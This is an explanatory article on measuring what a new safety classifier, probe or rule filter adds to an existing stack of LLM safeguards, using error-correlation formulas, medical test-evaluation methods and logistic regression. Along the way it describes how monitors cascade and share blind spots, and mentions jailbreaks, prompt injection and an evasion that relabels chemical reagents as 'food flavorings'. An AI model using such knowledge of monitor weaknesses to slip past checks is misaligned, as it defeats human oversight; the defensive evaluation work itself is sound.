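# Measuring what a safety classifier or probe adds to safeguards that fail together

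## What does it mean to ask what one safeguard adds?

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use safeguards, which are components that block, flag or prevent harmful use of the system or harmful actions by it. Refusal training trains the model itself to decline, say, a request for help with a nerve agent. Other safeguards run beside the model. A text classifier is a second, usually smaller, model that scores a conversation for harm, and a rule filter matches fixed patterns, such as a command that would delete a database. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. The model computes those numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic on its own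 defences, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Suppose a developer already runs several safeguards (the baseline stack) and somebody proposes adding another (the candidate). The developer needs to know the candidate's marginal gain, which is the change in the stack's performance when the candidate joins it. Researchers mostly publish standalone scores, which are measured without the other safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, note that researchers normally evaluate each of the standard safeguards alone. Ranking two candidates by standalone score can give the opposite order from ranking them by marginal gain.

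### A stack in use

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a current stack of safeguards for a model that the company considers able to find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. One layer is trained refusals, which are stricter for accounts that look risky. In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers, which serve the same purpose as probes, run while the model writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses output to the user, and a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue.

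Every conversation also passes through a two-tier monitor. In the first tier, fast classifiers check whether the content concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. If any of them flags the content, it goes to the second tier, a language model that OpenAI trained to sort responses into a taxonomy of threats and block the high-risk ones. Another monitor inspects the reasoning and actions of AI agents for signs that they are exceeding the user's instructions. It runs while the agent is acting, so harm can occur before it intervenes. Account enforcement, which ranges from extra review to bans, backs up all of these safeguards.

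OpenAI trains the model's biological refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", because it wants the layers to fail on different requests. Separate training is a sensible way to pursue this goal, but it isn't evidence that it worked. Testing that requires running the layers on the same harmful requests and counting the ones that get past both.

The published scores mostly don't measure what one safeguard adds. On a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran that test on the model alone and notes that it measures a single layer. The test doesn't show how many of the remaining 8.5% the classifiers would have stopped. OpenAI and its contractors also attacked the model with its safeguards switched on, but that tests the whole stack and doesn't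 show what any one part contributes. Measuring a safeguard's marginal gain requires testing the same cases with and without it.

### Veto, cascade, average

What a candidate can add depends on how the developer combines it with the other safeguards. Under a veto rule, any one safeguard can block. Astra's refusals and its monitor work this way, since either can stop a harmful answer. Yang (2026) explains in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that a harmful case then gets through only if every safeguard misses it, while a harmless case is blocked if even one safeguard fires. Adding a safeguard can therefore lower the stack's misses but never its false alarms. Two safeguards that each block 1% of harmless traffic will together block between 1% and 2% of it, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

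In a cascade, a safeguard that uses little compute decides which cases a more compute-intensive one examines. OpenAI's two-tier monitor is a cascade, and so is Anthropic's design, in which a probe screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a fine-tuned language model. In a trial on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and that the complete system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the compute used. The first stage can escalate readily because escalating an exchange doesn't block it. A harmless exchange is blocked only if both stages err, but a harmful exchange that the first stage doesn't escalate never reaches the second, so no candidate for the second stage can catch it.

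The last method averages the scores and applies a single threshold to the result. For the exchanges that the probe escalates, Anthropic's production system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score,

where the scores are logits, unbounded numbers that rise with the estimated probability of harm. A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 average to −0.25. With every threshold at zero, a veto rule would block that exchange on the probe's score alone, and the average lets it pass. Averaging keeps information that a veto discards, namely how sure each safeguard was. Correlation matters for averaged scores too, though the arithmetic differs from the arithmetic of plain blocks and misses.

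### Scoring a single safeguard

All of these designs need the same few measurements. Take a safeguard that a developer has run on 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard blocks | 900 | 10 |
| Safeguard lets through | 100 | 9,990 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the safeguard lets through, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it catches, here 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks or flags, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. Medical writers call recall "sensitivity" and use "specificity" to mean one minus the false-alarm rate.

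Most classifiers and probes produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more harm but also disturbs more harmless users. The safeguard's operating point is the chosen threshold together with the resulting recall and false-alarm rate. For many of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Plotting recall against the false-alarm rate over all possible thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

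False alarms can disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the extra checks can slow, pause or stop such work, including defensive cybersecurity. Facing the same trade-off, Anthropic deliberately accepted a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to lower its classifiers' false-positive rate, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

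A gain in recall therefore means little unless we also know how the false-alarm rate changed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's safeguarded models on requests it had already sorted into harmful and benign. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the miss rate fell from 33.8% to 17.1%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 4.7%. The newer stack may be better at telling the two kinds of request apart, but a stricter threshold on the old stack would also have lowered the miss rate and raised the false-alarm rate. We can't separate these explanations with only one operating point for each stack.

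### The same problem in medicine

Diagnostic medicine has long distinguished how good a test is from what it adds to the tests a doctor has already done. Cook's 2018 commentary, *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, uses heart disease as its main example. Cardiologists have known for decades that cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes predict heart disease, and their risk models already include these factors, so a new blood marker has to improve on those models. Many promising markers were strongly associated with cardiovascular disease but hardly changed the models' AUC, which led to some pessimism about this line of research.

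The AUC may partly explain the disappointing result. It depends only on how a model ranks patients, and Cook warns that it can fail to reflect large changes in estimated risk, even among patients for whom those changes matter clinically. So when a good marker seems to add nothing, it may repeat what the doctor already knew, or the AUC may be too insensitive to show what is new. The same two explanations apply when a probe scores well alone but barely changes the measured performance of a stack of safeguards. The established risk factors correspond to the baseline stack, and the new marker corresponds to the candidate safeguard.

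### The joint miss rate

For two safeguards under a veto rule, the overlap has an exact formula. Let p₁ be the miss rate of the baseline and p₂ that of the candidate, both measured on the same harmful cases. The joint miss rate is the share of those cases that both miss, and this is what reaches the outside world. Now write each safeguard's results as a column of ones and zeros, with a one for every miss. The error correlation φ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two columns. Their covariance is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, and the standard deviation of each column is √(p(1−p)). Since a correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, rearranging gives

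joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ · √(p₁(1−p₁) · p₂(1−p₂)).

People who argue for stacking safeguards often multiply the miss rates. If one layer misses 10% and another misses 5%, they expect only 0.5% to get past both. This leaves out the second term, so it is correct only when φ = 0. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe multiplication as the special case of zero correlation.

The size of the second term can change which safeguard a developer buys. Suppose the baseline is the safeguard from the table above, which misses 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the developer can afford only one of two candidates.

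| | Misses alone, of 1,000 | Of these, also missed by the baseline | φ with the baseline | Missed by baseline plus candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 50 | 45 | 0.61 | 4.5% |
| Candidate B | 300 | 30 | 0 | 3.0% |

Tested alone, A is much better than B, missing 5% of harmful requests while B misses 30%. But the baseline also misses almost all of the requests that A misses. Of the 100 harmful requests that get past the baseline, A misses 45 and catches 55. B misses 30% of these too, so it catches 70 and adds more to the baseline than A does, despite its worse standalone score.

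The comparison holds only if A and B add the same number of false alarms, because otherwise a safeguard that blocks everything would come out best.

Adding A still more than halves the leak, from 10% to 4.5%. Correlation generally reduces the gain from a second safeguard, but some gain remains as long as the second catches anything the first missed. But a developer who multiplied A's miss rate by the baseline's would predict a leak of only 0.5%, one-ninth of the actual figure. A would tie with B if it shared 30 misses with the baseline, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.38, and would beat B if it shared fewer.

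φ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. If the baseline misses 10% and the candidate misses 5%, the maximum is about 0.69. Candidate A's φ of 0.61 therefore indicates nearly complete overlap, although it looks moderate on the usual scale for correlations. The identity assumes that both safeguards receive the same input. In a deployed stack they may run one after another, and a safeguard that rewrites the prompt or prepends a warning to it changes the input to the next one.

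Classifiers can make the same errors because they see the same text. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings" in its answers. A classifier that sees only the answer is likely to miss this, and a second such classifier is likely to miss it for the same reason. A classifier that reads the request along with the answer has a better chance of catching it.

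Yang tested whether multiplying two safeguards' miss rates predicts how often both miss, using 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, so 1.1% should have got past both if their errors were unrelated. In fact, 5.2% did, which corresponds to a correlation (φ) of about 0.43 between their misses. For a rule filter that missed 13.4% and a judge that missed 10.5%, multiplication predicted that about 1.4% would get past both, and 1.3% did. The prediction was therefore too low by a factor of almost five for two safeguards of the same kind, but nearly right for two of different kinds. The actions were written as test cases, and nobody was adjusting them to get past the safeguards, so the second result doesn't show that multiplication would work against a determined attacker.

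Gain over the baseline, which seems the natural replacement for the standalone score, depends on which safeguard was in place first. Adding A to the baseline cuts the miss rate by 5.5 percentage points, to 4.5%. If the developer had started with A, which misses 5%, adding the old baseline would have cut the miss rate by half a point, to the same 4.5%. The gain also varies with the test cases, because φ does, and an adaptive attacker influences those cases by changing the inputs in response to the safeguards in place. This leaves open whether gain over a baseline is the right criterion when safeguards tend to fail on the same cases.

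## Does a standalone score predict what a safeguard will add?

Most published comparisons of safeguards concern guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which are language models trained to label a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. Researchers usually run every guard on the same labelled cases and rank the guards by a single number. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, did this for products from several companies, including Enkrypt AI, where they work. They passed each model output through each guardrail separately and logged the verdicts. Such logs are enough to count the cases that two guardrails both miss, but the paper's main metric scores each guardrail on its own.

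### Scoring one guard at a time

That metric is a version of F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 ignores harmless cases that a guard correctly lets through, so a program that flags everything can outscore real models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) gives an example from R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge records of agent behaviour and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 0.690. Five real models scored between 0.30 and 0.57. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.702, barely more than that program, although it raised false alarms on only 3% of the safe records.

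Two real guards can also have nearly the same F1 but differ greatly in how often they flag harmless content. *Exstill* (2026) compares its own guard models with four public ones on 72,229 items from 21 benchmarks. Its larger model scored within a point of one Qwen3Guard model on F1, but it flagged 9.8% of harmless content, while the Qwen model flagged more than twice as much.

The AUC takes harmless cases into account, but it averages over all thresholds, including some that nobody would use. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore also reports each guard's recall at a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. One of its two tracks covers decomposition, where a user splits a harmful task into steps that look innocent. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard had similar AUCs on that track, 0.913 and 0.897, but at the 10% limit Llama Guard caught 83% of the harmful cases and Qwen3Guard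 caught 69%. Both did worse on prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. Llama Guard's recall there was 49% and Qwen3Guard's was 24%.

Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is the most useful of these scores for a developer, because it compares classifiers that wrongly flag the same share of harmless requests. But the 10% limit is lenient, a hundred times the 0.1% that Anthropic's researchers often used. Developers of guards that read a model's internals use similar scores. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives AUCs and, separately, false-positive rates on five datasets of supposedly harmless queries.

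A guard's score also depends on the test prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, and Qwen3Guard-8B scored highest, with 85.3% correct. It was right on 91.0% of the prompts from public datasets but on only 33.8% of the 145 new ones. These two figures aren't quite comparable, because more than a third of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless and only 10 of the new ones are. But the totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught more than 80% of the harmful public prompts and at most about 36% of the harmful new ones. Young suspects that public prompts had leaked into the guards' training data. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B scored only 6.5 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones.

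A standalone score is an unreliable estimate of how a guard will perform on unfamiliar inputs, even when the guard is used alone. Whether the score helps a developer make decisions about a stack of safeguards depends on what they want the guard for.

### Replacement, triage and add-on

In *Comparative accuracy* (2006), Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues complained that most studies of medical tests didn't compare the new test with the tests already in use, so they had no equivalent of a trial's control arm. They proposed that researchers first state the new test's role. It can replace an existing test, run before it as triage, or run after it as an add-on, and each role calls for a different measurement.

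**Replacement.** MRI replaced myelography, an older X-ray technique, for finding spinal cord injuries. To justify a replacement, Bossuyt and colleagues want researchers to compare the accuracy of both tests, preferably by giving both to the same patients and checking the results against the same reference standard. Comparisons of guard models already work this way, so they suit a developer who runs one guard and is considering another in its place. They aren't enough if other safeguards stay in place, because replacing the guard also changes how much it overlaps with them.

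A **triage** test determines who goes on to the existing test. Doctors use the Ottawa ankle rules, a short checklist, to decide which patients with an injured ankle need an X-ray. The purpose of such a test is to save the costlier test for people who may need it, not to improve accuracy, so it can be useful even if it scores poorly on standard metrics. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a test that catches 999 of every 1,000 sick patients but clears only 30% of the healthy ones. If one patient in a hundred were sick, its F1 would be about 0.03, but it would still be useful because it would spare that 30% further testing and miss almost nobody who was sick.

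The first stage of a cascade is a triage test, and its standalone miss rate is the most it can add to the cascade's miss rate. Suppose a probe misses 5% of harmful exchanges and the classifier behind it would miss 10% if it saw everything. The cascade then misses between 10% and 15%. It misses 10% if the classifier would also have missed every harmful exchange the probe misses, and 15% if the classifier would have caught them all. To find the actual loss, Bossuyt and colleagues suggest checking only the patients whom the triage test clears and the existing test flags. A developer can do the same by running the second stage on a sample of the traffic that the first stage didn't escalate and checking what it flags.

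Triage can even increase the number of cases found when the follow-up test is scarce. Bouttell and Hawkins (2021), in *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained*, modelled rapid COVID-19 tests given before laboratory tests. When laboratory capacity was limited, triage let the health service test more people and identify more infections, especially when the rapid test raised few false alarms. Human review is often the scarce resource in a stack of safeguards. If reviewers can't look at everything, a first stage with a low false-alarm rate may be more useful than one with very high recall.

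**Add-on.** An add-on test is given to patients whom the existing tests have cleared or left undecided. Bossuyt and colleagues use the example of positron emission tomography (PET), an expensive scan that doctors may reserve for cancer patients in whom ultrasound and computed tomography found no distant spread. PET can change the result only for patients in whom it finds something, so a study can leave out everyone the earlier tests flagged and verify the diagnosis only where PET is positive. This gives the number of extra correct diagnoses and extra false alarms.

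A candidate that joins a stack under a veto rule is an add-on in this sense. A developer could copy the design by running the candidate on traffic that the stack let through and having people check only what the candidate flags. This would count the extra catches and extra false alarms, but it wouldn't measure the candidate's recall, because nobody would have checked the unflagged traffic for harm.

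Add-ons can also remove false alarms. General practitioners who screen for depression with two questions get fewer false positives, without losing any true cases, if they also ask whether the patient wants help. Safeguards can do the same by blocking only if a second component agrees. *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, a guide to reporting studies of diagnostic tests, recommends that researchers state whether one positive result is enough for a diagnosis or whether all the tests must be positive. If the results are strongly correlated, it suggests reporting the correlations and considering whether one of the tests could be dropped.

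For an add-on under a veto rule, the two standalone miss rates leave a wide range of possible gains. Suppose that p₁ and p₂, the miss rates of the baseline and the candidate, sum to less than one. The gain is p₁ minus the joint miss rate. The joint miss rate can be as low as zero and can't exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, so

max(0, p₁ − p₂) ≤ gain ≤ p₁.

In the earlier example, the baseline misses 10%. Candidate A misses 5%, so it must add between 5 and 10 percentage points. Candidate B misses 30%, so it can add anything from 0 to 10. A actually added 5.5 points and B added 7. A better standalone score raises the guaranteed minimum gain, but a candidate that is worse than the baseline isn't guaranteed to add anything. Where the gain falls within the range depends on how much the candidate's misses overlap with the baseline's, which only a joint test can measure.

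### Adding a fourth judge or a set of rules

Yang ran such a test on safeguards for AI agents. The data are 1,119 proposed actions, such as shell commands, of which 560 are labeled as ones to block, 180 as ones to warn about and 379 as ones to leave alone. The stack has a rule layer, which compares the text of each action with 174 patterns, and four language-model judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Claude models from Anthropic. Every layer returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review, which hands the decision to a person. Yang counted misses in two ways. A review is a miss under the strict count, because nothing has stopped the action yet, but a catch under the lenient count, which Yang calls "primary".

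Yang left out each of the four judges in turn, giving four baselines of three judges. Yang then added either the rule layer or the missing judge to each baseline and counted how many actions the new layer caught that the baseline had missed. The results below use the strict count.

| Baseline of three judges | Harmful actions missed, of 560 | Caught by the rule layer | Caught by the fourth judge |
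|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-5.5 | 19 | 17 | 0 |
| With GPT-5.5 | 22 | 19 | 3 |
| With GPT-5.5 | 25 | 22 | 6 |
| Without GPT-5.5 | 32 | 28 | 13 |
| Sum | 98 | 86 | 22 |

The standalone scores don't predict this. The rule layer alone misses 13.9% of the harmful actions, and the four judges miss 13.3% on average.

But the sums exaggerate the difference. All four judges miss the same 19 actions, so those 19 appear in every row. The rule layer stops 17 of them, and its total of 86 counts each of those 17 four times. If we count every action once, 41 get past at least one baseline. The rule layer catches 35 of these, and the fourth judges together catch 22. Within a single row no action is counted twice, and the rule layer catches more in all four rows.

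Yang also added a pack of extra rules for cloud services to the rule layer. The pack cut the layer's standalone miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it added no catches to any of the four baselines, so a developer who already ran three judges would have gained nothing from it. Most of the standalone improvement came from one corpus, where all four judges had already caught every action that the pack newly caught. The improvement was real, since the pack's author hadn't used that corpus to write the rules. Yang warns against concluding that extra rules are always redundant, because the result comes from one pack and fewer than twenty newly caught actions.

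A standalone score can also make a layer look less useful than it is. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns misses 85.7% of harmful actions, and most developers would discard it on that figure. Yet it added a total of nine catches across the four baselines, while the cloud pack added none. The full rule layer contributes far more than the blocklist, so Yang withdrew an early claim that the layer with the worst standalone score contributes the most.

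These counts cover only harmful actions. The rule layer is valuable because it overlaps little with the judges, but this also means that most of its false alarms are new. On 246 harmless actions from two of the three corpora, the rule layer raised 17 false alarms, or 6.9%. Each of the four judges wrongly flagged at most one of those 17 actions. Adding the rule layer to three judges would therefore interrupt at least 14 harmless actions that the judges had let through, nearly 6% of the total. Yang reports misses and false alarms separately and doesn't compare the additions at an equal false-alarm rate, so the table can't show which layer a developer should add.

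### Equivalent independent layers

To compare stacks whose layers have different miss rates, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of layers. Let g be the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). If n independent layers each missed a share g of the harmful cases, all of them would miss a share gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the joint miss rate of the real stack and solving for n gives

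n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

Two layers with uncorrelated misses give n = 2. The two judges in the previous section each missed 10.5% under the lenient count and jointly missed 5.2%, so n is 1.32, meaning that together they protect about as well as one and a third independent judges. The rule layer that missed 13.4% and the judge that missed 10.5% have a g of 11.9% and a joint miss rate of 1.25%, so n is 2.06. Because this is above 2, the two layers miss the same cases slightly less often than they would by chance.

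Complete overlap gives n = 1 only if the layers have equal miss rates. The joint miss rate can be no higher than the lowest individual miss rate, so n can't fall below

floor = ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g).

The floor rises as the miss rates move apart. Candidate A and the earlier baseline have an n of 1.17, but their floor is 1.13, so this is little evidence that a second layer contributes anything. For the blocklist paired with a judge, the floor is at least 1.83. That leaves so little room below 2 that the pair's n values of 1.91 to 1.97 are hardly evidence of near-independence.

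Under the strict count Yang found the following.

| Stack | n | Floor | Harmful actions missed, of 560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.22–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 | 27–53 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 | 19 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 | 7–14 |

On these data, the rule layer with any single judge missed fewer harmful actions than all four judges together. Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang later added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on two of the corpora. It scored between 1.26 and 1.34 when paired with the other judges, within the range for pairs of judges generally, and 1.83 when paired with the rule layer.

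The measure n describes the overlap between layers, not their accuracy. Two layers that each miss half of all harmful actions, with uncorrelated errors, score a perfect 2 but together still miss a quarter of those actions. n can even fall when a layer improves. On the corpus where the cloud pack had most of its effect, the pack lowered n for every pairing of the rule layer with a judge, for example from 1.96 to 1.71, although the number of jointly missed actions stayed the same. The pack reduced the rule layer's miss rate and therefore g, so the same joint miss rate corresponded to fewer layers. A developer can use n to choose which layers to try together, but the count of extra catches measures the gain.

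### How far the result carries

The rule layer had an advantage on most of these data. It comes from AgentTrust, Yang's system for checking agent actions, and the developers had tuned the rules on one of the three corpora. They also wrote a second, larger corpus and added rules when its cases exposed gaps. The rule layer misses about 6% of harmful actions on each of these two corpora, but 52.9% on the third, which covers cloud services, databases and similar infrastructure that the default rules weren't designed for.

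Low overlap helps much less at that miss rate, because the rule layer lets through about half of what the judge misses. When Yang compared stacks directly on the larger in-house corpus, a rule layer with a judge beat two judges in all 12 comparisons under the strict count. On the external corpus, it won only one of 12. Yang had planned to report as a main finding that rule-and-judge stacks are better, but withdrew the claim.

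The gap between the two kinds of pairing also narrowed when Yang used 558 shell snippets from RedCode-Exec, another team's collection of risky code. Every layer missed most of the snippets. On a scale from 0 at the floor to 1 at independence, the rule-and-judge pairs scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own data. They still scored higher than the pairs of judges, which scored 0.11 to 0.19.

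Even on the original data, Yang didn't establish that the rule layer and the judges fail independently. A sample correlation near zero is compatible with a moderate true correlation, particularly when the estimate depends on only 7 to 14 joint misses. Yang had required in advance that the odds of one layer missing an action change by less than a factor of two depending on whether the other layer missed it. None of the four pairs met this criterion after correction for multiple tests. Under the lenient count, three had too few joint misses to meet it even if their errors were completely unrelated. Yang discarded a looser criterion that all four pairs met, because a pair of judges with plainly correlated errors also met it.

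The reason for the overlap between judges is also uncertain. They may share blind spots, or some actions may be hard for any judge. Yang estimated how much of the excess in joint misses comes from difficulty, rating each action by how many of the other layers got it wrong. The estimate ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on which layers did the rating and how Yang counted reviews. That range is too wide for the remainder to be good evidence of shared blind spots.

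The contrast between the pairings seems robust, and it held up better than the standalone scores when Yang collected the Claude judges' verdicts again, with fixed model versions and the tasks delivered as files. One version of Sonnet, the middle of the three Claude tiers, had raised false alarms on 6 of the 379 harmless actions in an older set of verdicts and raised 76 in the new set. A version of Opus, the largest tier, went from 48 misses to 72. The pairs of judges still scored 1.20 to 1.37 on the measure of equivalent layers, and the pairs with the rule layer scored 1.88 to 2.18, close to the original results. This is some reason to trust the contrast for pattern-matching rules and general-purpose chat models. Yang tested no probes or fine-tuned classifiers, so how much they overlap with judges still has to be measured.

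How the "review" verdict was counted changed more conclusions than any of these problems did. GPT-5.5 returned it on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more often than any other layer. Under the lenient count, which treats a review as a catch, GPT-5.5 misses 1.4% of harmful actions and is easily the best judge. It misses 9.8% and is ordinary if reviews don't count as catches. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed with this choice, including the one about the value of a fourth judge, and the lenient count favoured GPT-5.5 each time. When GPT-5.5 joined the three Claude judges, it caught 21 more actions under the lenient count, eight of them through reviews. That was almost as many as the 22 that the rule layer caught.

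Guard models with an intermediate label raise the same issue. Qwen3Guard can label content "controversial". *Exstill* reports F1 scores using whichever reading of that label, safe or unsafe, scores better on each benchmark, but a deployed system has to use the same reading throughout. Escalating a case to review counts as a catch if trained reviewers see every escalated case before anything happens, but it adds nothing if nobody reviews the case.

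## How do nested logistic models test whether a safeguard adds information?

Counting extra catches, as Yang did, can't distinguish a safeguard that has new information from one that flags more. Medical statisticians deal with this by fitting two regression models, one that predicts disease from the established risk factors and a larger one that also includes the new marker. The models are called nested because the larger contains every term of the smaller. The statisticians then test whether the larger model fits better than it would if the marker were useless.

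### Fitting the two models

Suppose a developer has a set of labelled cases, with a baseline score x and a candidate score y for each. Logistic regression works with the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that the case is harmful. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log-odds of 2.2 to about 90%. The smaller model is

log-odds of harm = a₀ + a₁x

and the larger is

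log-odds of harm = b₀ + b₁x + b₂y.

If the baseline stack contains several safeguards, both models include a separate term for each. The larger model combines scores in the same way as Anthropic's weighted average of its probe and classifier, and the regression estimates the weights from the labelled cases.

The software looks for the coefficients that make the observed labels most probable. It measures fit by the log-likelihood, which is the sum over all cases of the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. A harmful case that the model gives a 90% probability of harm contributes ln 0.9, or about −0.1, while one given only 10% contributes about −2.3. The total is never positive, and a better fit brings it closer to zero.

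Say the smaller model reaches a log-likelihood of −412.6 and the larger one −408.1. Some improvement is no surprise, because the larger model can always match the smaller one by setting b₂ to zero. The likelihood-ratio test doubles the difference:

2 × (−408.1 − (−412.6)) = 9.0.

If the candidate adds nothing and the sample is large, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, because the larger model has one extra coefficient. It averages 1 and exceeds 3.84 in 5% of samples. It reaches 9.0 in only about 0.3% of samples (p ≈ 0.003), so the developer can be fairly confident that the candidate has some information the baseline lacks.

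The Wald test uses only the larger model. It divides the estimate of b₂ by its standard error and compares the ratio with a standard normal distribution. In large samples it nearly agrees with the likelihood-ratio test, so a Wald ratio of 3 corresponds to a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 9.

### What the added coefficient means

The coefficient b₂ is the change in the log-odds of harm for each extra unit of the candidate's score, among cases with the same baseline score. If b₂ is 0.7, one extra unit roughly doubles the odds, which raises a 1% probability of harm to about 2%, or a 50% probability to about 67%. A candidate that only repeats the baseline will have a b₂ near zero, however well it predicts harm on its own.

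The coefficient b₂ doesn't measure how much more harm the stack will catch. Its size depends on the candidate's units, since multiplying every score by ten divides b₂ by ten and leaves the p-value unchanged. The gain also depends on how often the candidate gives a high score, so a probe that fires on one harmful case in ten thousand can have a very large b₂ and still catch almost nothing.

b₂ can even be negative. Imagine a baseline classifier that overreacts to chemical vocabulary, and a candidate that simply measures how much of that vocabulary a request contains. Among requests with the same baseline score, those with more chemical terms may be less likely to be harmful, because the vocabulary explains why the classifier scored them so high. A weighted average could use this to remove false alarms. A veto rule, which can only add blocks, couldn't. A significant coefficient is evidence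 that the candidate carries information, but whether the stack can use the information depends on how the developer combines the scores.

### Testing the same hypothesis twice

Medical researchers commonly test a new marker twice, first by testing its coefficient and then by testing whether it raised the model's AUC. The results often conflict. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) cites a study of whether body mass index helps to predict high-grade prostate cancer. Its coefficient was highly significant (p = 0.001), but the rise in AUC from 0.718 to 0.725 was not significant (p = 0.6).

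Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012), in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, proved that both tests have the same null hypothesis, the claim of "no effect" that a test tries to reject. Their theorem concerns true risks, meaning the actual probability of disease given x alone and given both x and y. If the two risks are equal for everyone, the ROC curves are identical and so are the AUCs. The converse, that equal AUCs imply equal risks, is harder to prove.

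By a classic result of Neyman and Pearson, no rule based on x and y can catch more cases at a given false-alarm rate than a threshold on the true risk given both. A threshold on the risk given x alone is one of those rules, so its ROC curve can never rise above the other curve. If the areas under the two curves are also equal, the curves must coincide. Identical ROC curves in turn mean that the two risks have the same distribution, and therefore the same variance. But the risk given x is just the average of the risk given x and y over the possible values of y, from which it follows that

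variance of risk(x, y) − variance of risk(x) = mean of (risk(x, y) − risk(x))².

When the variances are equal, the right-hand side is zero, so the two risks are equal for every case (strictly, with probability one). Pepe and colleagues prove the same equivalence for several other measures of improvement, including net benefit, which weighs correct detections against false alarms.

This theorem shows why counting extra catches can be misleading. Suppose a candidate has no information beyond the baseline's score, and the risk of harm rises with that score. Lowering the baseline's threshold could then catch as much harm as adding the candidate under a veto rule, with no more false alarms. A candidate with new information will improve the ROC curve of the best possible combination, though the theorem doesn't establish how much.

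Pepe and colleagues illustrate the two tests with renal artery stenosis, a narrowing of the artery that supplies the kidney. Doctors need a risky procedure to confirm it, so they first estimate a patient's chance of having it from clinical data. The researchers used data from 142 patients to combine age, body mass index and abdominal bruit (an abnormal sound of blood flow) into a baseline score. In 284 other patients, 67 of whom had stenosis, they fitted models with and without serum creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. The coefficient for log creatinine was 0.70 with a standard error of 0.19, a Wald ratio of about 3.7. Adding creatinine raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.82.

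They then added random noise to the creatinine values to create a weaker marker and repeated the tests.

| Test | Creatinine | Creatinine with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wald test of the coefficient | p < 0.001 | p = 0.009 |
| DeLong test of the AUCs | p = 0.014 | p = 0.12 |
| Bootstrap test of the AUCs, refitting both models each time | p < 0.001 | p = 0.02 |

The bootstrap draws new samples at random from the original patients. For the noisier marker, a researcher relying on the DeLong test would have found no evidence of improvement, although the coefficient was clearly significant in the same patients.

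Even for the original marker, creatinine, the practical gain was less certain than one might infer from the p-value. With the threshold set to send 80% of the patients with stenosis for the procedure, adding creatinine reduced the share of healthy patients sent from 44% to 31%. But the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a 22-point fall to a 6-point rise. Showing that a marker has some information takes far fewer patients than measuring its benefit at one threshold.

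### Why the DeLong test fails here

The DeLong test, published in 1988, is the usual way to compare two AUCs computed on the same cases. It divides the difference between the AUCs by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution, as *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* describes.

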